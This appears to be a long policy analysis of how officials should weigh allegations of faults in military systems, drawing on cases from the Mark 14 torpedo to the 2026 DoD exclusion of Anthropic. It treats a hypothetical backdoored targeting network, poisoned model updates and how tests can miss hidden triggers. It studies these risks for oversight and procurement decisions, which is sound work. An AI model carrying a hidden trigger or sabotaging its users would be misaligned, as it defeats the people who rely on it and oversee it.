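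A supplier that loses its contract after reporting a fault will probably report less next time. There is no good direct evidence of this for weapons, but there is some from aviation. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. Those controllers had feared punishment for their own mistakes, so the effect on a company reporting a faulty product could be quite different.

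In a laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues (1995), most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) found no such effect among air traffic controllers, although nearly half of their collision alerts were false. The controllers could check each alert against the radar, while most people can't check a tornado warning. None of these studies is about officials who receive allegations, but they suggest that officials should explain a false alarm to the gun's crew and show them the evidence.

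An enemy could exploit officials who withdraw a weapon whenever someone reports a fault. In 1943 a captured British airman told German interrogators that aircraft were finding U-boats by homing in on radio waves from Metox, a receiver that warned the boats of radar. German engineers found that Metox did leak radio waves, which confirmed that homing was possible but not that aircraft were doing it. The navy then ordered crews to switch the receiver off. The aircraft were using a new radar that Metox could not detect. The order left crews without warning of older radars and delayed the search for the real cause.

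### The Chinook Mk 3

In July 1995 the British Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. It wanted these eight, the Mk 3s, for special forces and expected them to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998, according to the National Audit Office (2004), which audits government spending for Parliament.

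The new displays did not fit the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force's Chinooks had a fully digital cockpit, but one would have exceeded the programme's budget, so the ministry chose a mixture of old instruments and new screens. Officials thought this was similar enough to the Dutch cockpit that a safety case could rely on the resemblance. The contract therefore did not require anyone to analyse the software to British standards. But the argument from similarity failed because no other helicopter had this mixed cockpit.

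The ministry had accepted all eight helicopters from the contractor by December 2001. They met the contract, and in some respects exceeded it, but nobody could show that the flight instruments met British safety standards. The ministry restricted the helicopters to flying above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where the pilot could navigate by looking outside. They were useful only for limited trials. One of the avionics contractors later offered access to some of the software data, but the analysis would have been slow and expensive, and it might have failed because the older code did not suit the method.

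The ministry grounded the Mk 3 because it lacked evidence that the aircraft was safe, although no one had proved a fault. By contrast, it had released the Mk 2 against its own test centre's advice.

| Date | What the ministry did with the Mk 3 |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | Had accepted all eight, which then went into storage |
| June 2004 | Chose a project called Fix to Field to make them airworthy for special operations |
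| March 2007 | Cancelled Fix to Field and decided to convert them to the simpler Mk 2 standard |
| December 2007 | Placed the main conversion contract |
| 2010 | Expected to use them to enlarge the Chinook fleet in Afghanistan |

In a second report, in June 2008, the National Audit Office put the total cost of the eight helicopters at about £422 million, or roughly £53 million each. This was 63% more than the original estimate, and it excludes some of the cost of keeping a stopgap in service.

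As a stopgap, the ministry added a night-flying package to some of its Mk 2 helicopters for about £70 million. This took nine months, while ordinary purchasing could have taken up to five years. But the package made the aircraft harder to fly and became a key risk to their airworthiness, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The ministry kept one type of helicopter on the ground because its displays might be unsafe, and as a result sent special forces out at night in another type with a known safety problem.

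The committee also said that troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. The number of casualties this caused is hard to estimate, because nobody can say which journeys a Mk 3 would have replaced. The ministry disputed part of the criticism, replying in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009) that commanders had enough helicopters until mid-2006, when it began planning to send more troops. The 2004 audit had found 38% less helicopter lift than the ministry's planning assumptions required, but those assumptions were about possible wars, not what commanders in Afghanistan had asked for. Even by the ministry's account, troops needed more helicopters for more than three years before the Mk 3s could help.

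By then the ministry was in a hurry, and it decided to convert the helicopters before asking Boeing, their manufacturer, what the work would cost. The estimate later rose by 70%. The ministry replied that asking Boeing would have endangered Fix to Field before anyone had decided to cancel it. The auditors thought the conversion would have been unnecessary if Fix to Field had moved faster. They described the conversion as £85 million more expensive but "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", FlightGlobal reports.

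Refusing to send crews into cloud with unproven instruments was reasonable. Most of the cost came from the delay in finding another way to make the Chinook Mk3 helicopters usable. In *MoD response to PAC report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2009), defence minister Quentin Davies called the episode "a very bad case". The Ministry of Defence now promises not to sign a contract until it has arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety.

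### The F-35 "kill switch"

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that many European air forces fly. In March 2025, after President Trump cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European news outlets asked whether the United States could disable its allies' F-35s remotely. The idea seems to have begun as a social media rumour, according to *There Is No Kill Switch* by Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* notes that such claims had circulated before.

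Belgium's chief of defence said on 5 March that he had "no indication" that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. Lockheed Martin pointed to both statements in an email to journalists on 8 March. Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's F-35 office said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch".

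These denials are only moderately strong evidence. Those who reported no indication of a switch may not have looked for one, and Lockheed's email added little to the statements it cited. The Pentagon office was best placed to know, but it would also have reason to deny a real switch. A better argument against the claim is that the United States has little need for a switch. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that foreign F-35s would "quickly be hobbled" without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks. They could still fly without software updates, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

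Buyers could check very little of this themselves. Many electronic components are sealed, and owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. An American unit programs and tests the mission data for Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and others, and US policy bars these countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States. According to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and got a final refusal in 2009. Israel negotiated an exception that lets it install its own software and do major maintenance itself.

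In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not verify this. Its follow-up, *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026), argued that encryption and the need for continued support strictly limited what an owner could change.

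It is hard to find a sale that the rumour prevented. Portugal and Canada said in March 2025 that they were re-examining their choice of fighter, but Canada was in a trade war with the United States and Portugal had not yet committed to a new fighter. Defence24's *Switzerland will pay more for fewer F-35s. Europe continues buying American fighters* describes what happened later:

- Denmark decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more, despite its dispute with Washington over Greenland.
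- Switzerland will probably get 30 instead of 36, because the price rose.
- Portugal was seriously considering the F-35 in October 2026, alongside European aircraft, and had not decided.

Germany's options also included ordering more F-35s after its joint fighter project with France collapsed (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*). Governments may have worried about American control and bought the aircraft anyway because they had no good alternative.

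Foreign buyers of the F-35 do depend on the United States, so a rival can make them uneasy without spreading a false rumour. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) stresses American control of the F-35's core source code, much as Western analysts do. An official who dismisses the rumoured kill switch still has to plan for losing American support. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019, mainly for buying a Russian air-defence system, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had already paid for.

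### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy made the opposite mistake with the Mark 14, the main torpedo of its newer submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. That month the submarine *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes without sinking a ship, and its captain questioned whether they worked. Other crews soon complained too. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, trusted its own records and tended to blame the crews' aim and maintenance. Clay Blair tells the story in *Silent Victory* (1975).

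The torpedo had three separate faults.

| Fault | What settled it | Time since the US entered the war |
|---|---|---|
| It ran about 10 feet too deep | Shots through a fishing net, June and July 1942 | 8 months until the bureau agreed |
| Its magnetic exploder often fired early or not at all | No single test; Admiral Nimitz ordered crews to disconnect it in June 1943 | 18 months |
| Its contact exploder often failed on a square hit | Drops onto steel plate, late summer 1943 | Almost 22 months until corrected torpedoes went to sea |

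Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in western Australia, arranged the net test. His crews set torpedoes to run at a chosen depth, fired them through the net and measured the depth of the holes, which averaged 11 feet below the setting. The bureau objected to his methods, so he repeated the test and got the same result. The bureau then ran its own trials and conceded on 1 August 1942 that the torpedoes ran too deep. Its earlier tests had used practice heads that weighed less than the real warhead. Its depth recorder also had much the same error as the torpedo's depth control, so the recordings did not reveal the problem.

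Correcting the depth exposed a problem with the magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed under a ship's steel hull. The Navy had tried an early version on an old submarine in 1926, and one of the two torpedoes passed under it without exploding. Nimitz's order to stop using the exploder covered only his own fleet, so submarines under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop it, used it for about another six months.

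With the magnetic exploder disconnected, crews depended on the contact exploder. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker, then fired torpedo after torpedo into its side from a nearly perfect angle, and none exploded. The captain took his last torpedo back to Hawaii for inspection. Lockwood, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had crews fire others at an underwater cliff until one failed, and divers recovered it. His staff then dropped torpedoes with dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plate. When they struck squarely, about 70% of the exploders failed, because the impact jammed the firing pin. Glancing blows worked more often, so the best-aimed shots had been the most likely to fail. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, and torpedoes fitted with it went to sea at the end of September 1943.

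The bureau had a reasonable argument at first. Crews do miss, and a captain who sees no explosion can't tell whether the torpedo was faulty or badly aimed. But firing a few torpedoes into a net could show which explanation was right, and the bureau left the admiral in Australia to arrange the test. Nobody can say how many more ships the submarines would have sunk with a working torpedo. Torpedoes that exploded early also put crews at greater risk, because they could warn the target and reveal the submarine's position.

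### What makes a mistake cheaper

Reversible steps do less harm if the claim turns out to be false. A commander can switch the gun from automatic to manual fire in seconds, and back just as easily. Nimitz's order was also easy to reverse, because crews could reconnect the magnetic exploder. Excluding a supplier is much harder to undo. In 2025 Turkey was still negotiating to return to the F-35 programme, and by then it had flown its own stealth fighter.

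Temporary measures can also last for years. The ministry introduced the Chinook night package in 2003 as a short-term fix, and in 2009 it still didn't expect the first improved helicopter until late 2011. An official who restricts the gun should set a date to review the restriction and assign someone to gather the missing evidence by then.

A false alarm does even less harm when a good substitute is available. The engineer's claim is only about the latest version of the network. If the base kept the previous weights and their hash matches the one from the trials, engineers can reload a network that passed 600 tests. If the claim is false, the base loses only the improvements in the update. The F-35's owners have no such substitute ready. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI estimates that building a credible British force without the aircraft would take a decade and "vast investment".

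More frequent attacks make both acting needlessly and waiting too long more harmful. At ten attacks every 270 days, one night without the gun lets an average of 0.015 more drones through. If ten drones attack every night, it lets four more through. But an enemy who attacks every night also has far more chances to use the marking, which makes it more dangerous to wait for a full investigation. Officials facing nightly attacks can reload the old network and post a sentry at once, because both steps help if the engineer is right and do little harm otherwise. They can fly the painted drones past the gun during the next lull, when tying it up for half a day does the least harm.

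## How much evidence each kind of intervention needs

Officials who receive the engineer's allegation have options besides reloading the old network and posting a sentry. These range from copying the gun's files, which harms nobody, to barring the supplier from government work. The more harm a step would do if the engineer is wrong, the more evidence officials should want before taking it.

### Eight steps

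| Step | What it means for the gun | Who would order it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Copy the weights, software and logs | Commander | Hours |
| Question the supplier | Ask what changed in the latest version | Contracting officer | A day to ask, perhaps weeks for a full answer |
| Run extra tests | Paste the marking onto pictures, then fly painted drones | Programme office, with the commander | Days |
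| Restrict the function | The crew picks the targets by day, the network by night | Commander | Minutes |
| Pause the system | The crew picks the targets at all hours | Commander for one base, the service for all | Minutes for one gun |
| Return to an earlier version | Reload the weights that passed the trials | Programme office | Hours, if the base kept the file |
| Replace it | Buy a different gun | The service's acquisition officials | Months or years |
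| Exclude the supplier | Stop giving it new federal contracts | The service's suspending and debarring official | At once, if the official suspends it |

DoD publishes a list of the officials who can exclude a supplier. The other entries follow the usual division of duties, in which a commander controls how a unit uses its weapons, a programme office controls which software those weapons run, and a contracting officer gives the supplier instructions under the contract. The autonomous weapons directive has no procedure for allegations, so a service would benefit from naming the responsible officials before it receives one.

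The alleged fault is a failure to fire, so during a pause the gun stays on and the crew, instead of the network, chooses targets from the radar and camera. The order of the steps from mild to harsh can also differ between systems. Going back to an old version is a harsh step if the new one closed a serious security hole, but for the gun it is probably milder than a long pause, because it restores the base's automatic protection.

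### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true and *C* the cost of taking a step if the claim is false. *L* is the loss that the step avoids if the claim is true, after subtracting what the step itself costs. Officials who act expect to waste (1 − *p*) × *C*, and officials who wait expect to lose *p* × *L*. Acting is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, so *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

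Both *C* and *L* should be measured relative to the next milder step. Suppose the gun's crew already picks the targets by day, and the commander is considering a full pause. Let *C*, the harm from an unnecessary pause, be 1. This covers the extra drones that would get past a crew working by hand at night. If the engineer is right, a night raid by marked drones might do 400 units of damage, on the same scale, that the crew could have prevented. If the chance of such a raid before the investigation ends is one in five, *L* is 80. The threshold is then 1/81, or about 1.2%. Based on the engineer's report alone, the probability is 4.8%, which is enough for a pause.

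Moving from a pause to excluding the supplier does far more harm if the claim is false, because the service has to find another gun and someone to maintain it, and an innocent company loses its business. It also adds less benefit, because the pause already protects the base. If the harm is 60 and exclusion would avoid a further loss of 40, mainly by keeping the supplier's other products out of service, the threshold is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. Even when the gun's file doesn't match the reviewed one, officials reach only 33%, well below this threshold.

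The next table gives the expected cost of being wrong if officials stop at each step.

| Probability that the claim is true | Stop at the restriction | Stop at the pause | Exclude the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (report alone) | 5.8 | 2.9 | 58 |
| 33% (report, and files differ) | 40 | 14 | 41 |
| 71% (two independent engineers) | 85 | 29 | 18 |

An official who compared exclusion only with the restriction, and not with the pause, would find a *C* of 61 and an *L* of 120, which give an apparent threshold of only 34%. At a probability of 40%, that official would exclude the supplier, although a pause would provide two-thirds of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

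The bottom row of the table also overstates the case against the supplier, because 71% is the probability that the gun does not fire at marked drones, not the probability that the supplier is to blame. The network could have learned the rule by accident. If half of such faults are accidental, the probability that the supplier is to blame is about 35%, and officials should keep the pause but not exclude the supplier. With one engineer and a mismatched file, that probability is about 17%.

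The least burdensome steps need hardly any evidence. If the burden of copying the files is 0.005 and the benefit of having untouched copies would be 10, copying is justified when the chance of a fault is above 0.05%. That chance was 0.1% even before anyone complained, so the base should routinely copy its files and logs.

Unlike other interventions, a test doesn't avoid any loss by itself, but it is worth running if the result could move the officials' probability across a threshold. Suppose examiners paste the marking onto pictures and the network's labels don't change. If the probability was 4.8% before the test, it falls to about 1%, just under the threshold for a pause, and the commander can hand the gun back to the network. If it was 33%, it falls only to 9%, and the pause should continue. An official can do this calculation for each possible result before ordering a test, and can postpone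 the test if every result leads to the same decision.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

These values are guesses, since nobody has measured the damage from a raid that hasn't happened. Putting them in a formula arguably makes them look more respectable than they are. An official who wants to keep the gun running can also choose a small *L* and present the result as arithmetic.

But the threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so officials can work out how wrong their guesses would have to be to change the decision. At 4.8%, a pause is justified if *L* is at least 20 times *C*. Officials guessed 80 times, so a pause would still barely be justified if the raid were only a quarter as damaging as they feared. At 33%, exclusion is justified only if *L* is at least twice *C*, which would require an *L* of 120, three times the guess. People who disagree about the value of a parked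 aircraft may still agree on whether the true ratio is above or below these figures.

The starting probability is a more serious weakness. If one gun in 10,000 has such a fault, rather than one in 1,000, the engineer's report raises the probability to only 0.5%, and the pause is no longer justified. Estimating *C* and *L* more carefully does not fix this. Officials can, however, write down all three figures before an allegation arrives, when nobody yet has a reason to distort them, and record who changes them afterwards.

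Deciding by judgement alone involves the same guesses. A commander who leaves the network on at 4.8% has in effect decided that *L* is less than 20 times *C*. With a one-in-five chance of a raid, that means a raid would do less than about 100 times the harm of a needless pause. The formula makes this assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

### What if the feared loss is enormous?

Suppose an anonymous message claims that the gun will one day shoot down an airliner and start a war. If that loss would be a million times as bad as a pause, the probability needed to justify a pause is about one in a million, and almost any message would meet that threshold. The next message could lower the threshold further by claiming something worse. An enemy could therefore keep guns out of automatic mode at every base by sending some emails.

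Part of the answer is that the calculation leaves out the disasters that working by hand could cause. A crew could fail to stop a swarm that the network would have stopped, and that could start a war too. Anyone who counts remote disasters in *L* has to count them in *C* as well. Also, a person inventing a fault can invent a huge one as easily as a small one, so a more frightening message shouldn't get more credit, and perhaps should get less.

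These replies help but don't settle the matter, because officials can't list every remote disaster on both sides. A fixed minimum of evidence is more dependable. Officials could require at least one specific detail that someone else can check, such as a marking, version number, date or file, before taking any step that weakens the base's defence. The engineer's report meets this requirement but the message about the airliner doesn't, though the message might still be a reason to copy the files and try to find out who sent it.

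A minimum standard of evidence is needed because an enemy can send false reports. In the invented population of 100,000 guns, officials receive 50 true reports and 999 false ones. Pausing after every report causes losses of 999 but avoids losses of 4,000, so it is a good policy. If an enemy adds more than about 3,000 false reports that look like the others, the policy does more harm than good. Requiring a checkable detail makes false reports harder to produce and quicker to dismiss, but it will occasionally exclude a vague warning from a frightened employee that is true.

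A pause also needs a time limit, because officials may still have doubts after they have run every test available. Suppose the probability that the engineer is right is stuck at 9% after the test with pasted pictures. Flying painted drones may not lower it much, because if the engineer is right, the most likely explanation is that the description of the marking is slightly wrong, which would make both tests miss the problem. With a threshold of 1.2%, the formula would keep the crew working by hand indefinitely. The Chinook Mk 3 helicopters were in a similar position and sat in storage for years.

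When a pause reaches its limit of, say, 14 days, a more senior official should have to choose between renewing it and finding something better. The suspect network shouldn't be put back in charge automatically. For the gun, the better option is to reload the earlier weights. Once engineers have done that, continuing the pause prevents very little further loss, so continuing it requires stronger evidence.

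### Suspension and debarment

A commander can switch the gun to manual without proving to a court that the engineer is right. But American law does set standards of evidence for excluding a supplier. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) sets one standard for a temporary exclusion and another for a longer one.

| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Adequate evidence", and a need for immediate action | "Preponderance of the evidence", unless a court has already convicted the supplier or found it liable |
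| When new contracts stop | At once | At once, when the official proposes debarment |
| Time for the supplier to respond | 30 days from the notice | 30 days from the notice |
| Maximum length | 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask, unless legal proceedings begin | Generally three years |

Adequate evidence means enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. Officials should consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether anyone has corroborated the important allegations, and what they can reasonably infer. They should also look at basic documents such as contracts and inspection reports. An indictment counts as adequate evidence by itself. Preponderance of the evidence means that the claim is more likely true than not, which is a probability above 50%. The regulation gives no percentage for adequate evidence. A 4.8% chance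 hardly supports a reasonable belief, but lawyers could argue about whether a 33% chance does.

The same arithmetic justifies a lower standard of evidence for the shorter step. If suspending the gun's supplier for a year would cost 20, compared with 60 for debarment, and would avoid 30 of the 40 in losses, the threshold for suspension is 40%.

The legal standards are about misconduct, though, not about whether a product works. The listed causes include fraud, falsified records and wilful failure to perform a contract. An official can also act on any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on whether the supplier is a responsible contractor. A supplier that acted honestly but whose network learned a bad rule from its training pictures probably hasn't given cause for either step. Even if the evidence shows a cause, the official doesn't have to act, and should consider factors such as whether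 the supplier reported the problem itself, cooperated with investigators and corrected its procedures. That gives suppliers some reason to disclose faults. The regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish the supplier.

Excluding a supplier may not make the base safer. Agencies may continue the supplier's existing contracts unless the agency head directs otherwise, so the suspect gun could stay in place and even keep receiving updates. The agency does need a compelling reason to add new work or extend the contract. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) includes urgency, the needs of national defence and the lack of any other supplier among its examples of a compelling reason. A company that makes something nobody else can is therefore hard to exclude completely.

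DoD's document also names the officials who decide. They are the Deputy General Counsel for Contractor Responsibility in the Air Force, an Assistant General Counsel in the Navy, and the Director of Soldier and Family Legal Services in the Army. These are legal posts, so whoever fills them will rely on the investigator to explain why a mismatched hash matters and what innocent causes it could have.

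The wording of these rules is changing. Since 17 February 2026, DoD's contracting officers have used a rewritten version of the regulation's part on contractor qualifications, which keeps both standards. The government has also proposed new text for the part with the definitions. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* notes that lawyers widely expected final rules during 2026, so an official should check the text in force when making a decision. Separate supply-chain statutes, which the government used against Anthropic in 2026, have their own tests.

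### The exclusion of Kaspersky

Governments can exclude a supplier without showing that it has done anything wrong. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security gave most federal agencies 90 days to start removing software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company. She acted under a statute that covers any "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk to federal information systems. The company had about two months to respond before a final decision in December. A law that Congress passed in November and the President signed in December went further, barring every federal agency, including DoD, from using any Kaspersky product or service from 1 October 2018.

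Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, set out the department's reasons in his opinion for the appeals court:

- Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence and other government officials.
- Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept communications that crossed Russian networks.
- Antivirus software has broad access to the computers it protects, so an attacker who controls it can do serious damage.

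None of these is a claim that Kaspersky had sabotaged anything. One expert told Congress that Russia could exploit the software even if the company did not knowingly cooperate. Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its complaint that Homeland Security officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

Officials were therefore judging a different kind of claim from the engineer's, which is about what the network does and can be tested. The case against Kaspersky was that Russia could use the software as a weapon, based on a law, a location and the way antivirus programs work. Little of this was in doubt. Officials had to estimate how likely Russia was to take the opportunity and how much damage it would do. *C* was low because Kaspersky was only one of the world's top four cybersecurity vendors, so agencies could buy from other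 companies. With *L* very large, even a modest chance of exploitation would pass the threshold.

That only works if *C* leaves out most of the harm the ban did to Kaspersky. The company lost an important customer and said that the ban had badly damaged its reputation. The reasoning also applies to any supplier in a country with similar laws, and a company can't rebut it by pointing to a clean record, because the claim is about what might happen. Requiring a minimum of checkable evidence doesn't help much here either, because the Russian law was easy to check.

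Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The appeals court ruled against it on 30 November 2018. The court asked whether the burden on the company was so far out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that the purpose must be a cover for punishment. Courts applying this test consider whether a less burdensome law was possible, for example one that set an end date, imposed conditions or let the company correct the problem. But they don't require the burden to be proportionate, so a ban can pass even if it does more harm than good. In the earlier ruling, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stressed that the government must be able to act quickly against perceived threats.

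If a hostile state could compel the gun's supplier in the same way, officials might have good grounds to stop buying from that supplier, and they should give that as their reason. The risk of compulsion would raise the starting probability of a planted fault, but it wouldn't show that this gun has one. If officials instead cited the engineer's untested claim to justify the decision, they would make the next engineer's report harder to judge.

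### Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025

A supplier can also restrict a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians.

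Microsoft acted on 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article and before the review finished. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

The evidence was partial. The reviewers did not open the unit's files, out of respect for customer privacy. They examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, and found support for "elements" of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show how much storage a customer used, but usually not what was in it. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. A Reuters report carried by Dawn,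 *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), described the findings as preliminary.

Microsoft did not need proof of mass surveillance for a step of this size. It could restore the subscriptions if the review cleared the unit, and it kept *C* low by leaving other services alone. Ending all its work for the Israeli military on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend.

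It is less clear how much harm the step avoided. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions. If the unit did move the data, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did little for the people whose calls were recorded.

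## The exclusion of Claude from US defence systems in 2026

In 2026 the US government excluded the American company Anthropic as a supplier after it refused to lift limits on how the military could use Claude, its family of large language models. Two federal courts reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite results within a month of each other. They applied different statutes, but also drew different conclusions from some of the same events.

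### The contract terms

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and DoD had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for DoD allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

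That autumn DoD asked for a new clause that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. DoD held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

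On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

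### The memorandum of 2 March

Hegseth announced the result before DoD had written its risk assessment. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the four-page memorandum on the next working day. He was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

| Risk that Michael named | What Lin found in the evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude could contain backdoors or hidden biases | Nothing described how a backdoor would work, and DoD did not claim that its own audit had found one |
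| Claude could drift, getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model does not change by itself, and a new one replaces it only after DoD's tests and approval |
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | The company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations | The company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if DoD called to ask |
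| Anthropic had become hostile | The company had criticised DoD's position in public, and one executive had questioned a use of Claude |

The first three are claims about technology, which engineers can check in the same way as the allegation about the gun. Lin assessed them largely from declarations by Anthropic's staff. These declarations are stronger evidence than a party's statements usually are, because the government did not challenge them even though it had good reason to.

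The executive had asked a software vendor that worked for DoD about Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Anthropic put media reports in the record that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or ethics. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei had told DoD that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

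The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. This is a more plausible route for sabotage, since a supplier controls what it trains, but it is not the memorandum's central claim.

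### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. On 5 March DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all DoD systems within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September. The order also barred contractors from using the products in DoD work.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
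|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do to a product or system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on how it works | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |
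| What officials can protect | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Supplier's chance to respond | The statute requires none in advance | Before the decision, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Court that hears a challenge | A district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Both address future risk, so officials don't have to show that the supplier has already done something wrong, as they generally would for suspension or debarment. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

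### The district court's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Openly refusing a contract term is not covert. The government replied that a company hostile enough to criticise DoD in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no evidence for that inference and thought sabotage would be surprising after months of cordial negotiation.

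She called the record "slim". Its only analysis of the risk was Michael's memorandum, and the government no longer defended the memorandum's main part. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which weakens the claim of sabotage. If every supplier's model is equally hard to inspect, that may be a good reason to test all of them more carefully, but it doesn't help officials decide which supplier to exclude.

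The record also did not include DoD's own tests. Before a new Claude model is deployed on DoD systems, DoD and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision. The department never explained why those tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases. Such tests often miss hidden triggers, but that is true of every supplier's models, so DoD would still have needed some reason to suspect Anthropic's.

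Lin also found procedural errors. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion the law requires. DoD's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but Michael held a different post.

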